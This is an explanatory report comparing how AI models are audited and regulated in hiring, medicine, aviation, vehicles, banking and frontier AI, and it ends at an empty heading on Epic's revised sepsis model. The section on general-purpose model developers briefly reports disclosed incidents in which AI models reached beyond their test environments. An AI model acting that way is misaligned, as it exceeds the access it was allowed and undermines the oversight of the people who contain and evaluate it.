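For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (5%) and the required notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered, and some may not use any, so an outsider cannot tell whether a missing report or notice is a violation. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found only 44 public reports, covering 116 audits.

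The State Comptroller, New York's financial watchdog, reviewed how New York City enforced its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's report called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and how accurately it checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The city has promised to improve, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

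DCI Consulting has an interest in the matter because it is one of three firms that together produced more than half of the published audits. An employer chooses and pays its auditor, so a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one. A published report helps only if someone checks the work behind it, and the city's checks missed most of the possible violations.

### Laboratories to test models for hospitals

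Few hospitals could carry out a medical algorithmic audit themselves. Liu and colleagues note that an audit requires a combination of clinical and computing skills that medical schools do not normally teach. In late 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI, an American association of health systems, universities and technology companies, proposed a national network of assurance laboratories. The laboratories would test developers' models on data from several places and share the results, so that each hospital would not have to do all the testing itself.

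Critics, including some members of Congress, objected that the coalition includes large companies and hospitals that develop AI themselves. These companies and hospitals could gain influence over the tests that smaller competitors have to pass. The testing also costs money, and small hospitals can least afford it. Even if a laboratory tested a model for free, they would have to test it locally.

The laboratories would also need agreed criteria, and existing guidance offers few. Of the frameworks that *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* reviewed, 88% were mainly for research, and only 15.9% covered clinical measures such as predictive values or calibration.

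In September 2025 the coalition published guidance with the Joint Commission, which inspects and accredits most American hospitals. It asked hospitals to set up oversight of their AI tools, inform patients, protect data, train staff, assess risk and bias, monitor performance and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance was voluntary, and practical manuals and an optional certification were to follow. It left much of the checking to the hospital using a model, so a small hospital would still need its own experts or the money to hire them.

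## What medical device regulators require

Independent audits are mostly voluntary, but a company that sells a model for diagnosing or treating patients usually has to satisfy a regulator first. In the United States, that regulator is the FDA. It classes devices as low, moderate or high risk and examines most AI devices before they go on sale.

### Three routes to the American market

| Route | Kind of device | What the company has to show |
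|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance, named after a section of US law | Similar to a device already on the market | It is as safe and effective as the earlier device |
| De Novo classification | New, with low to moderate risk | General rules, plus any special ones for this type of device, give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Scientific evidence gives reasonable assurance that this particular device is safe and effective |

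Under 510(k), a new device must have the same intended use as an earlier device, called the predicate, and any new technology in it must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA accepts that a device with AI can be equivalent to a predicate without it.

This route can require little new clinical evidence because the company only has to compare its product with the predicate. Suppose the FDA cleared an earlier program for reordering a radiologist's queue after a test on stored X-rays. The maker of the pneumonia model could run a similar test and show that its model performs as well. Neither company would have had to show that its software speeds up diagnosis, and such software did not speed up diagnosis in the LungIMPACT trial. Small losses could add up over a chain of comparisons. If each new model were allowed to be 3 percentage points less sensitive than its predicate,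 five steps could take sensitivity from 90% to 75%.

A De Novo decision creates a new type of device, which other companies can later use as a predicate. On November 30, 2026, the FDA published such a classification for software that analyses images from a swallowable camera capsule. According to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026), the classification had applied since December 2023, and its special controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives. Later makers of this software must meet the same controls.

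According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), the FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of September 4, 2026, about 76% of them in radiology. The large majority were authorised through the 510(k) pathway. The list counts authorisations, so it does not show how many of these products hospitals use or how well they work there.

### The FDA's list of evidence

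The FDA set out the evidence it would like to see for AI devices in its January 2025 draft guidance.

| Evidence | What the FDA recommends |
|---|---|
| Test data | Keep them sequestered, so that developers cannot see them |
| Test sites | In general, use different sites from those that supplied the development data, for example at least three geographically diverse American ones |
| Reference standard | Explain how experts established the right answers, how uncertain these are and how much the experts disagreed |
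| Analysis plan | Fix the measures, pass marks and sample size before the study begins |
| Results | Give a confidence interval for every estimate of performance |
| Subgroups | Report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and equipment |
| Repeatability | Where feasible, measure the same patient again under the same conditions, then with other operators and devices |
| Uncertainty | Describe how uncertain the device's outputs are |

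None of this is binding. The FDA explains that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation, and a company may use another approach that satisfies the law. The document was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. It was a second-tier priority for fiscal 2026.

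The FDA's recommendations would prevent several of the errors that inflate test scores. The agency generally does not accept a main result without a margin of error, which must account for any patients who contribute several images. The company must also report any difference between the version it tested and the version it will sell.

The FDA warns that software can appear more accurate if it rejects poor images. Suppose two phone apps use the same model to detect a skin disease, but one has a stricter quality filter. That app will probably score better, because some of the images it rejects are difficult cases. If the filter rejects 20 of 100 patients with the disease and the model detects 76 of the other 80, the reported sensitivity is 95%. The FDA suggests calculating the worst case, which counts the rejected patients as missed and gives a sensitivity of 76%.

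Testing at three sites is better than testing at one, but it can still miss problems. If a model works badly at one hospital in five, testing at three randomly chosen hospitals would miss the problem about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). Results for subgroups can be just as uncertain. The FDA expects a company to test enough patients in a subgroup for a firm conclusion only if the company makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise, a "reasonable" number is enough.

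The agency also asks for evidence of how people perform when using the device. For software that helps doctors interpret images, this is usually a reader study, which measures how accurately doctors read images with the software's help. The company sets the pass mark and has to justify it on clinical grounds. It can therefore follow every recommendation and still sell a model that a particular hospital would consider too inaccurate.

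### Permission for future changes

Retraining the pneumonia model changes its weights, and a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission. A predetermined change control plan lets a company get permission for changes in advance. In the plan, the company describes the intended changes and how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release updates that follow it without a new submission.

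For example, the company might plan to retrain the model whenever hospitals adopt a new make of scanner. The plan could require a test on 200 new pneumonia patients, with the entire confidence interval for sensitivity above 85%, and a way to restore the old version if the new one fails. The plan could not include changing the model to detect lung cancer, because that would be a new intended use.

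The first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress formally authorised them, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The plans suit learned models well, but repeated updates give a bad version more chances to pass. If each retrained version is slightly too weak and has a 2.5% chance of passing its test by luck, the chance that at least one passes over ten updates is about 22%. Reusing the same test patients would increase the risk, because their X-rays would in effect become tuning data.

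### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Generative AI includes the language models behind chatbots. In August the agency published a discussion paper on how it might review such devices. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes the FDA as saying it is considering a new approach because a device may have too many possible inputs and outputs for testers to check a representative sample.

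The paper proposes judging risk by what the software does and by how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The first measure runs from giving information, to directing a user towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. A program that explains a cholesterol result would rank low on both measures, and one that changes insulin doses by itself would rank high. The amount of evidence could rise with the risk, but Covington points out that the FDA does not specify how much evidence each level would require or how the levels correspond to its existing device classes.

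Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) describes the proposed review as similar to the way doctors are evaluated. It would start with benchmarking, in which the company runs the finished device on reusable sets of test tasks. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* counts ten elements for these tests, covering matters such as safety, clinical skill and the behaviour of agents. Clinical confirmation would follow, by one or more of five methods:

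- running the device on real patients' past data
- running a silent trial, which the FDA calls shadow deployment
- having it deal with standardised patients, who present a prepared case
- asking clinicians to judge its outputs
- studying its use on new patients

Only some devices would need the last of these. This order makes sense because benchmarks are cheap and can eliminate weak devices early. But the confirmation method matters, because when Bean and colleagues tested chatbots with simulated patients, the results did not predict the failures they saw with real users. A device for the public could pass both stages and still fail in the same way unless confirmation included members of the public.

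*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a commentary by a specialist in device regulation, argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. Its more serious criticism is that the paper it discusses does not explain how a company should specify what a generative device must do. Without a specification, the company has no sound basis for setting pass marks.

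The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. A company might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watch for declining performance. Lenz notes that the agency has offered this exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

Monitoring a device in use can find problems too rare for any affordable trial to detect, but patients are harmed in the process. If a device seriously harms one patient in 1,000, about 3,000 patients must use it for there to be a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and on average three of them will be harmed. Someone also has to recognise the harm and connect it with the device. Relying on monitoring is therefore easier to defend for software that summarises notes for a doctor to check than for software that acts alone.

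Many generative AI devices will be built on another company's language model. The FDA would still evaluate the finished device, but the supplier could voluntarily file information about its model for device makers to refer to. The supplier could still change the model, so the agency asks how device makers could detect and respond to updates. The agency proposes no separate framework for AI agents, but it asks whether they need extra checks.

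*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* does not set policy. The FDA explains on its page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not state what evidence the agency will expect. It also leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do everything the paper discusses. Draft guidance on generative AI is another of the FDA's priorities for fiscal 2027.

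### Who wants what

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One industry response is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, whose members include device makers and suppliers of language models, supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them and to exclude software that does not legally count as a device. It also warns that badly judged rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment.

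Industry, clinicians and patients had disagreed in earlier consultations about how the FDA should regulate generative AI. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, considered the agency's existing powers sufficient. The American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market for the technology.

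A separate request about monitoring AI devices in use drew more than 100 comments. MedTech Dive reports that patients called for stronger reporting of problems after release, while medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it. Device companies opposed new requirements and asked the FDA to use its existing rules. These positions predate the August paper but are relevant to its proposed exchange, because patients would have less protection if the FDA accepted less evidence before release and nobody took on the extra monitoring.

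### Notified bodies in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, a company that sells a device above the lowest risk class usually needs a certificate from a notified body. This is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has appointed to assess devices. The EU has no central agency that reviews most devices before sale. Once it has the certificate, the company can put the CE mark on its product and sell it throughout the EU.

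Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, where IIa is the lower of two middle classes. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A notified body would therefore have to assess the pneumonia model. A company could argue for a lower class by showing that a radiologist still reads every X-ray soon enough.

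The notified body audits how the company develops and controls its products, and repeats the audit at least once a year. It also examines technical files, though for devices in the middle risk classes it may check only a sample. The company chooses and pays its notified body, as employers in New York choose their auditors, but national authorities supervise notified bodies and can withdraw their appointment.

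European law requires software to be designed for "repeatability, reliability and performance" in line with its intended use, but it does not list tests. Under official guidance, the clinical evidence for software addresses three questions. For the pneumonia model, these are whether the signs it detects are really associated with pneumonia, whether it processes X-rays accurately, and whether its output is useful for the intended patients. A company may rely on clinical data from an equivalent device if the two devices have similar clinical and technical characteristics, including their algorithms. The company also needs sufficient access to the other device's data, which makes it harder to rely on a competitor's evidence than under 510(k).

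The regulation was still not fully in force in 2026. Some software that companies self-certified under the older, looser rules can stay on sale until the end of 2028 if it meets certain conditions. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, including by removing the five-year limit on certificates and placing some software in lower classes. These changes need approval from the European Parliament and the member states. The EU's AI Act adds duties for many of the same devices.

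### Britain's AI Airlock

Great Britain's device rules are still based on the older European ones and allow companies to certify much of their software themselves. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plans to move many of these products into higher classes, which would require an outside assessment.

In 2024 the MHRA also set up the AI Airlock, a programme for working with companies and the health service on products that current rules handle badly. The products in its first phase included a language model that answers clinicians' questions from official guidelines, and a service that monitors other AI products for declining performance. Participants try out ways of producing evidence, such as evidence on how to detect invented answers, and the MHRA uses what it learns to write better rules. Taking part does not give a company permission to sell its product.

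A second phase, with seven products, was due to finish in spring 2026. In September 2025 the MHRA also set up a national commission to recommend a new framework for AI in healthcare. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that this work was still unfinished in October 2026, when British and American officials discussed their efforts to develop better rules for generative AI. The Airlock has therefore produced lessons for regulators, but no new standard of evidence that hospitals can rely on.

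### Which methods regulators ask for

The FDA's draft guidance is the most specific of these documents. The table compares it with the methods covered so far. "Asks for" means "recommends", since the guidance is not binding.

| Method | FDA's 2025 draft guidance | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Asks for | With sequestered data and a fixed plan |
| External validation | Asks for | In general, at sites that supplied no development data |
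| Local validation | Leaves out | Instructions should explain which inputs are suitable |
| Stress test | Asks for | Covers foreseeable changes in inputs, where the risk justifies it |
| Measuring distribution shift | Mentions | As a possible part of monitoring |
| Uncertainty estimates | Asks for | No particular method and no coverage guarantee |
| Mathematical proof | Leaves out | |
| Reader study | Asks for | Mainly for software that helps doctors read images |
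| Silent trial | Leaves out | The 2026 paper mentions it for generative AI |
| Randomised trial | Mentions | One of several possible kinds of study |
| Language model benchmarks | Leaves out | The 2026 paper proposes them |
| Safety case | Leaves out | Asks for a risk management file instead |
| Independent audit of the model | Leaves out | EU notified bodies audit the company and its files |
| Monitoring after release | Mentions | Generally optional under 510(k), but sometimes a condition on the other routes |

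The lack of a mathematical proof makes little difference for a model that reads X-rays, because nobody can state formally what the proof would have to show. The lack of local validation matters more to a hospital. The FDA regulates device makers and generally does not tell hospitals how to practise medicine, so it can ask for results from three sites but cannot test the model at every hospital that buys it. A hospital with unusual patients or an old scanner has to test the model itself.

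## Legal requirements in other sectors

Outside medicine, the law often leaves the examination of a model before release to the company that built it or the one that uses it.

| Sector | Main evidence before use | Who examines it | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit and similar uses in the EU, from December 2027 | Risk management, data checks, tests of accuracy and robustness | Usually the company that sells the system | No outsider before sale, but authorities can order a withdrawal |
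| Aircraft | Proof that the design meets each safety requirement | The aviation authority | The aviation authority |
| Cars in the United States | The maker's own tests against federal standards | The maker | No federal body before sale, but the regulator can order a recall |
| Cars in the EU | Tests, documents and audits | A national approval authority and its test laboratories | The approval authority |
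| Banks in the United States | A validation of the model | The bank's own validators, or outsiders it hires | The bank |
| General-purpose AI models in the United States | Internal controls and an outside audit, both voluntary | An auditor that the developer hires | The developer |
| General-purpose AI models in the EU | The developer's documents and tests | The developer, and the European Commission if it chooses | No outsider before release, but the Commission can restrict a model |

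### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act covers many sectors and applies its strictest requirements to two groups of "high-risk" systems. One group consists of stand-alone systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring, university admissions, credit scoring and border control. The other consists of AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including many medical devices.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date would apply to the pneumonia model.

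Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must manage risks throughout the product's life and test the software before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance. Article 10 requires its data to be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people the software will rank and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The company must also examine its assumptions about what the data measure.

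Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, show why those assumptions matter, using the example of a model that predicts how long employees will stay in a job. An employer might take a low forecast as a sign that an applicant lacks diligence, but that interpretation could be wrong even if the forecast is accurate, because people also leave over poor working conditions or better offers.

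Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. The company must state the accuracy level and the metric used in the system's instructions. The Act doesn't set a minimum level or require a randomised trial, so a company that sells hiring software can comply without showing that employers who use it hire better people.

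### Who may assess themselves

Before sale, every high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment, which checks it against these duties. For most stand-alone systems, including those for hiring and credit, the company does the assessment itself and no outsider has to approve the result. But makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may do their own assessment only if they have fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise, they need an assessment by a notified body, the kind of organisation that certifies medical devices.

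A company can also conclude that a system for a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. The company must document this conclusion before sale and register the system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Digital Omnibus, simplifies registration but lets authorities ask for the company's reasoning.

AI in a regulated product goes through that product's usual assessment. A notified body would therefore check the pneumonia model against both the AI Act and the medical device rules. The Omnibus allows bodies that already assess such products to check high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from July 27, 2026. That period ends about six months before the duties apply to these products, so they will need a separate designation under the AI Act to continue.

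Manufacturers of some other products may follow official standards instead of using a notified body, even if they add high-risk AI to the product. The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI intended only for convenience or efficiency. The definition would still cover software that stops lift doors from closing on someone, but not software that only shortens the wait for a lift.

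### Turning "appropriate accuracy" into a test

Technical standards are supposed to make these duties specific. A company that follows a standard officially recognised by the EU is legally presumed to meet the corresponding duties. In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The Omnibus cites the delay as a reason for postponing the duties, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies should have the standards before the duties apply. In late 2025, CEN and CENELEC were aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

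Accuracy needs a definition before anyone can test it. If 100 of 1,000 applicants are suitable for a job, software that rejects everyone is 90% accurate. A useful standard would therefore have to specify how a company chooses its measure, which people it tests the system on and how it reports uncertainty. A single minimum accuracy figure is unlikely to suit both hiring software and a medical device.

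Summaries of medical records are even harder to score. Mukundan and colleagues cite an evaluation of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. Of these summaries, 42% contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant, although the average potential for harm was low. A summary can also change "possible drug reaction" to "drug allergy" and still be mostly accurate. Testers have to count such changes separately, because an overall score could hide them.

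The same paper makes a more basic objection to test scores for chatbots. A benchmark average estimates performance on the benchmark's mix of questions. It applies to real use only if someone can justify assuming that users will ask a similar mix, and in open-ended conversation a user's next question depends partly on the chatbot's last answer. Mukundan and colleagues conclude that without this justification, the average cannot serve as a guarantee.

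Suppose a health chatbot answers 98% of routine questions correctly and 68% of questions about emergencies. If emergencies make up 10% of the benchmark, its average is:

*0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%*

If emergencies make up half of what users ask about, the average falls to 83%. A tester who knew the real mix of questions could correct for it, provided that users' emergencies resembled those in the benchmark. A company releasing a new chatbot to the public doesn't know the mix or whether the emergencies will be similar.

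This objection means that a benchmark cannot guarantee reliability, but it can still reveal faults. Failing 32% of emergency questions is a good reason to withhold the chatbot, whatever the mix. Mukundan and colleagues accept that averages can be meaningful for a narrow task with known users. For other uses, they want regulators to require explicit limits on the tasks, users, languages, tools and model versions that the evidence covers. They propose a "Validity Case", which the AI Act does not require. It resembles a safety case but sets out the evidence for each claim an institution relies on, and what happens if the evidence fails.

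### Aircraft

An airliner needs a certificate from an aviation authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and the authority can refuse to issue one. Developers usually show that their software is acceptable by following the standard DO-178C. They link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it, so that no code lacks a purpose. They also measure how much of the code the tests run. For the most critical software, the tests must make every decision in the code evaluate to both true and false.

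If a rule requires tests to make every decision in the code come out both ways, a trained network can meet it almost trivially. The code for the small network *f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)* needs only one decision, whether a number is negative and should become zero. A single test at *x* = 0.5 covers all the code, because the first unit receives 0.5 and the second receives −0.5, so the decision comes out both ways. A network with thousands of units can use the same few lines, so one test would probably cover its code too, even if the weights were badly wrong.

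Tracing requirements fails for a similar reason. An engineer can link the line of code that multiplies inputs by weights to a requirement to run the network, but cannot link an individual weight to a requirement such as "recognise the runway in rain", because the weights come from the training data.

EASA's 2024 concept paper sets out its proposed solution, "learning assurance". Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, document the training and test the model on independent data. They also check that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one they tested. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not fully autonomous ones. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on turning these ideas into formal specifications.

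EU aviation law had not yet incorporated the AI Act's requirements when the Omnibus passed in July 2026. Articles 2 and 3 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* require future aviation rules on AI safety components to take those requirements into account, but leave assessment to aviation's own authorities and procedures. An aircraft maker therefore cannot tell from the AI Act's deadlines when the certification process will be settled.

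The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Frozen models fit existing certification better because the authority can examine the exact version that will fly. The roadmap also proposes starting with lower-risk uses and relying on industry standards where possible. Two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE, formed a joint effort in 2019 to write a process for developing and certifying aircraft systems that contain machine learning. Their standard, ARP6983/ED-324, was still in preparation when EASA began its 2025 consultation.

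Neither testing nor a disciplined process can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion. Formal proof is of little help for a network that interprets camera images, so a safer design would let conventional software override outputs that could endanger the aircraft.

### Road vehicles

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which are set by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The agency does not approve models before sale, but it can test cars it buys, investigate defects and order recalls. Most of the standards concern equipment and crash protection, such as brakes, lights and airbags. A 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking includes track tests with pedestrian dummies, but these do not test whether software can drive in a city. Some states add their own checks. California, for example, requires a permit before a company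 can run driverless cars on public roads.

In the EU, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a vehicle model. A national authority examines a representative vehicle and the manufacturer's documents, usually with the help of an approved test laboratory, and can refuse approval. Approval in one member state is valid in the others. For fully automated vehicles, EU rules from 2022 also require the authority to assess the manufacturer's safety argument, audit its safety management and run tests on a track and on roads. A software update that affects an approved function may require the authority's agreement, whereas an American manufacturer can generally release one on its own responsibility.

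Type approval requires an independent authority to approve a vehicle model before it is sold, but a few weeks of tests can cover only a tiny share of traffic situations. Kalra and Paddock estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Neither type approval nor self-certification by manufacturers can therefore rely on test driving alone.

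UL 4600, a standard that the American organisation Underwriters Laboratories published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires the maker to write a safety case, an argument supported by evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes that the safety case should address, such as rare objects missing from the training data. An assessor independent of the developers then checks the case.

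UL 4600 does not specify how many miles a car must drive in testing or how low its crash rate must be, so two carmakers could both follow it and accept different risks. Federal law does not require carmakers to follow it. A carmaker that does gives regulators and courts a clearer record to examine after a crash, but it does not need NHTSA to accept its safety argument before selling the car.

### Banks

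Banks were validating statistical models long before most industries used machine learning. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of relying on models. It called for validation by people who neither developed nor used the model and had no stake in the result. The validators also needed enough expertise to find faults and enough authority to have them corrected. The guidance called this combination "effective challenge".

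Suppose a bank builds a model that predicts which borrowers will default within a year. The validators first examine its design, including the choice of data and the assumptions, and then compare its predictions with what borrowers did. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% risk, about 50 should default. If borrowers defaulted independently, the number would fall between about 36 and 64 in 95% of such groups, and 80 defaults would be strong evidence of a fault. But a recession can push many borrowers into default at once. The bank also has to keep monitoring the model while it is in use.

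The comparison leaves out rejected applicants, because the bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If the model rejects someone who would have repaid, the bank has no record of the mistake. Mukundan and colleagues describe the same problem in hiring, where employers observe the performance only of people they hire.

On April 17, 2026, the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but is looser in several ways.

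- It is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, though it may apply to smaller ones that depend heavily on complex models.
- Validation "generally occurs" before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may use a model first if it applies suitable controls, such as limits on its use.
- The quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, rather than on where the validators sit in the organisation.
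- Supervisors will not criticise a bank simply for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The third change is partly justified because a separate department can still do a superficial review. But it may make it easier for a bank to place validators close to the developers whose work they are supposed to challenge. The guidance still calls for "sufficient independence" and warns about conflicts of interest.

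Banks often buy models from vendors that keep their code and data secret. The bank is still responsible for checking that such a model suits its purpose and for comparing its outputs with real outcomes. A hospital that buys the pneumonia model is in a similar position, but hospitals have not had 15 years of practice at validating models under equivalent guidance, as banks have.

The revised guidance excludes generative AI and agents because they are new and changing quickly. The OCC announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and said it would issue a request for information about how banks use them. On November 4, the OCC (2026) also gave its examiners a framework for assessing these systems. Under the framework, risk depends mainly on the consequences of failure, so a simple agent that can make payments may need stricter checks than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal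 documents. Uses with more serious consequences may also need more independent validation. But the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the US government's new term for all AI.

In the United States, a bank validates the lending models it uses, under guidance that it need not follow exactly. In the EU, from December 2027, the company that supplies a credit-scoring system will be legally required to assess it, but usually no outsider will check that assessment before sale.

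### Developers of general-purpose models

The developers of the largest AI models have no American regulator comparable to the FDA or FAA. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of oversight each company should have: controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members that receives the reports.

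The accord set no dates, but in December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to hold a first board committee meeting by the January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline and release a new model before any audit is complete.

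The auditors are to assess whether the company's controls work, including those meant to stop models from breaking into other computer systems, which is also a narrower task than checking that a model is reliable. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. A good audit could make such incidents less likely, but it would not measure how often the model makes mistakes in a hospital's patient summaries. The companies also choose their auditors, as employers do under New York City's hiring law, and the accord creates no legal penalty for ignoring an unfavourable report.

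The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and to reduce serious risks. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the developer's documents are not enough to determine whether it complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk at EU level. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also restrict a model, order its withdrawal from the market and fine the developer.

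A developer does not need the European Commission's approval before releasing a model, so these requirements do not amount to premarket review. The evaluations cover the model's general risks, not its fitness for a particular job. If a company builds hiring software on a general-purpose model, the software must separately meet the high-risk duties, and the company will usually assess it itself. The Commission's AI Office supervises the software if the same corporate group made both the software and the model, with some exceptions. Otherwise, national authorities usually supervise it, and they may have no direct access to the underlying model.

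## What happened to systems after release

Many rules for models let a company vouch for its own product, so the first outside test may come only after people are using it. Outside tests also show how reliable the evidence gathered before release was.

### Epic's first sepsis model

In 2018, Epic released a model that scores every hospital patient's risk of sepsis at 15-minute intervals and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company developed it on data from 405,000 patient encounters. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The model came with medical record software that many hospitals already had, and by 2021 it had 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare.

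That year, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they called the first independent validation. They used scores from 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and found an AUROC of 0.63. The table shows the results at a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
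| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of all hospitalisations. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight of them to find one case.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains why Epic's figures were higher. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores generated after clinicians had intervened.

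A later study of 77,000 patients confirmed that accuracy depends heavily on when the scores are taken. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports an AUROC of 0.87 for scores from the whole hospital stay but only 0.53 for scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

In response to the 2021 study, Epic said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. But a higher threshold could not have improved the low AUROC. The company added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. That would be a benefit, but staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each of them. Epic also denied that the model was secret, since customers could see its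 formula and accuracy figures. That access helps a hospital's own analysts more than outside researchers.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled independent tests of this model and others from Epic.

| What the model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in independent tests |
|---|---|---|
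| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death (end-of-life care index) | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Later tests largely confirmed Epic's figure for the deterioration model, so a developer's own results are not always too high. In one of the pooled studies, the sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals and was lowest at the two where sepsis was most common.

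### The revised version

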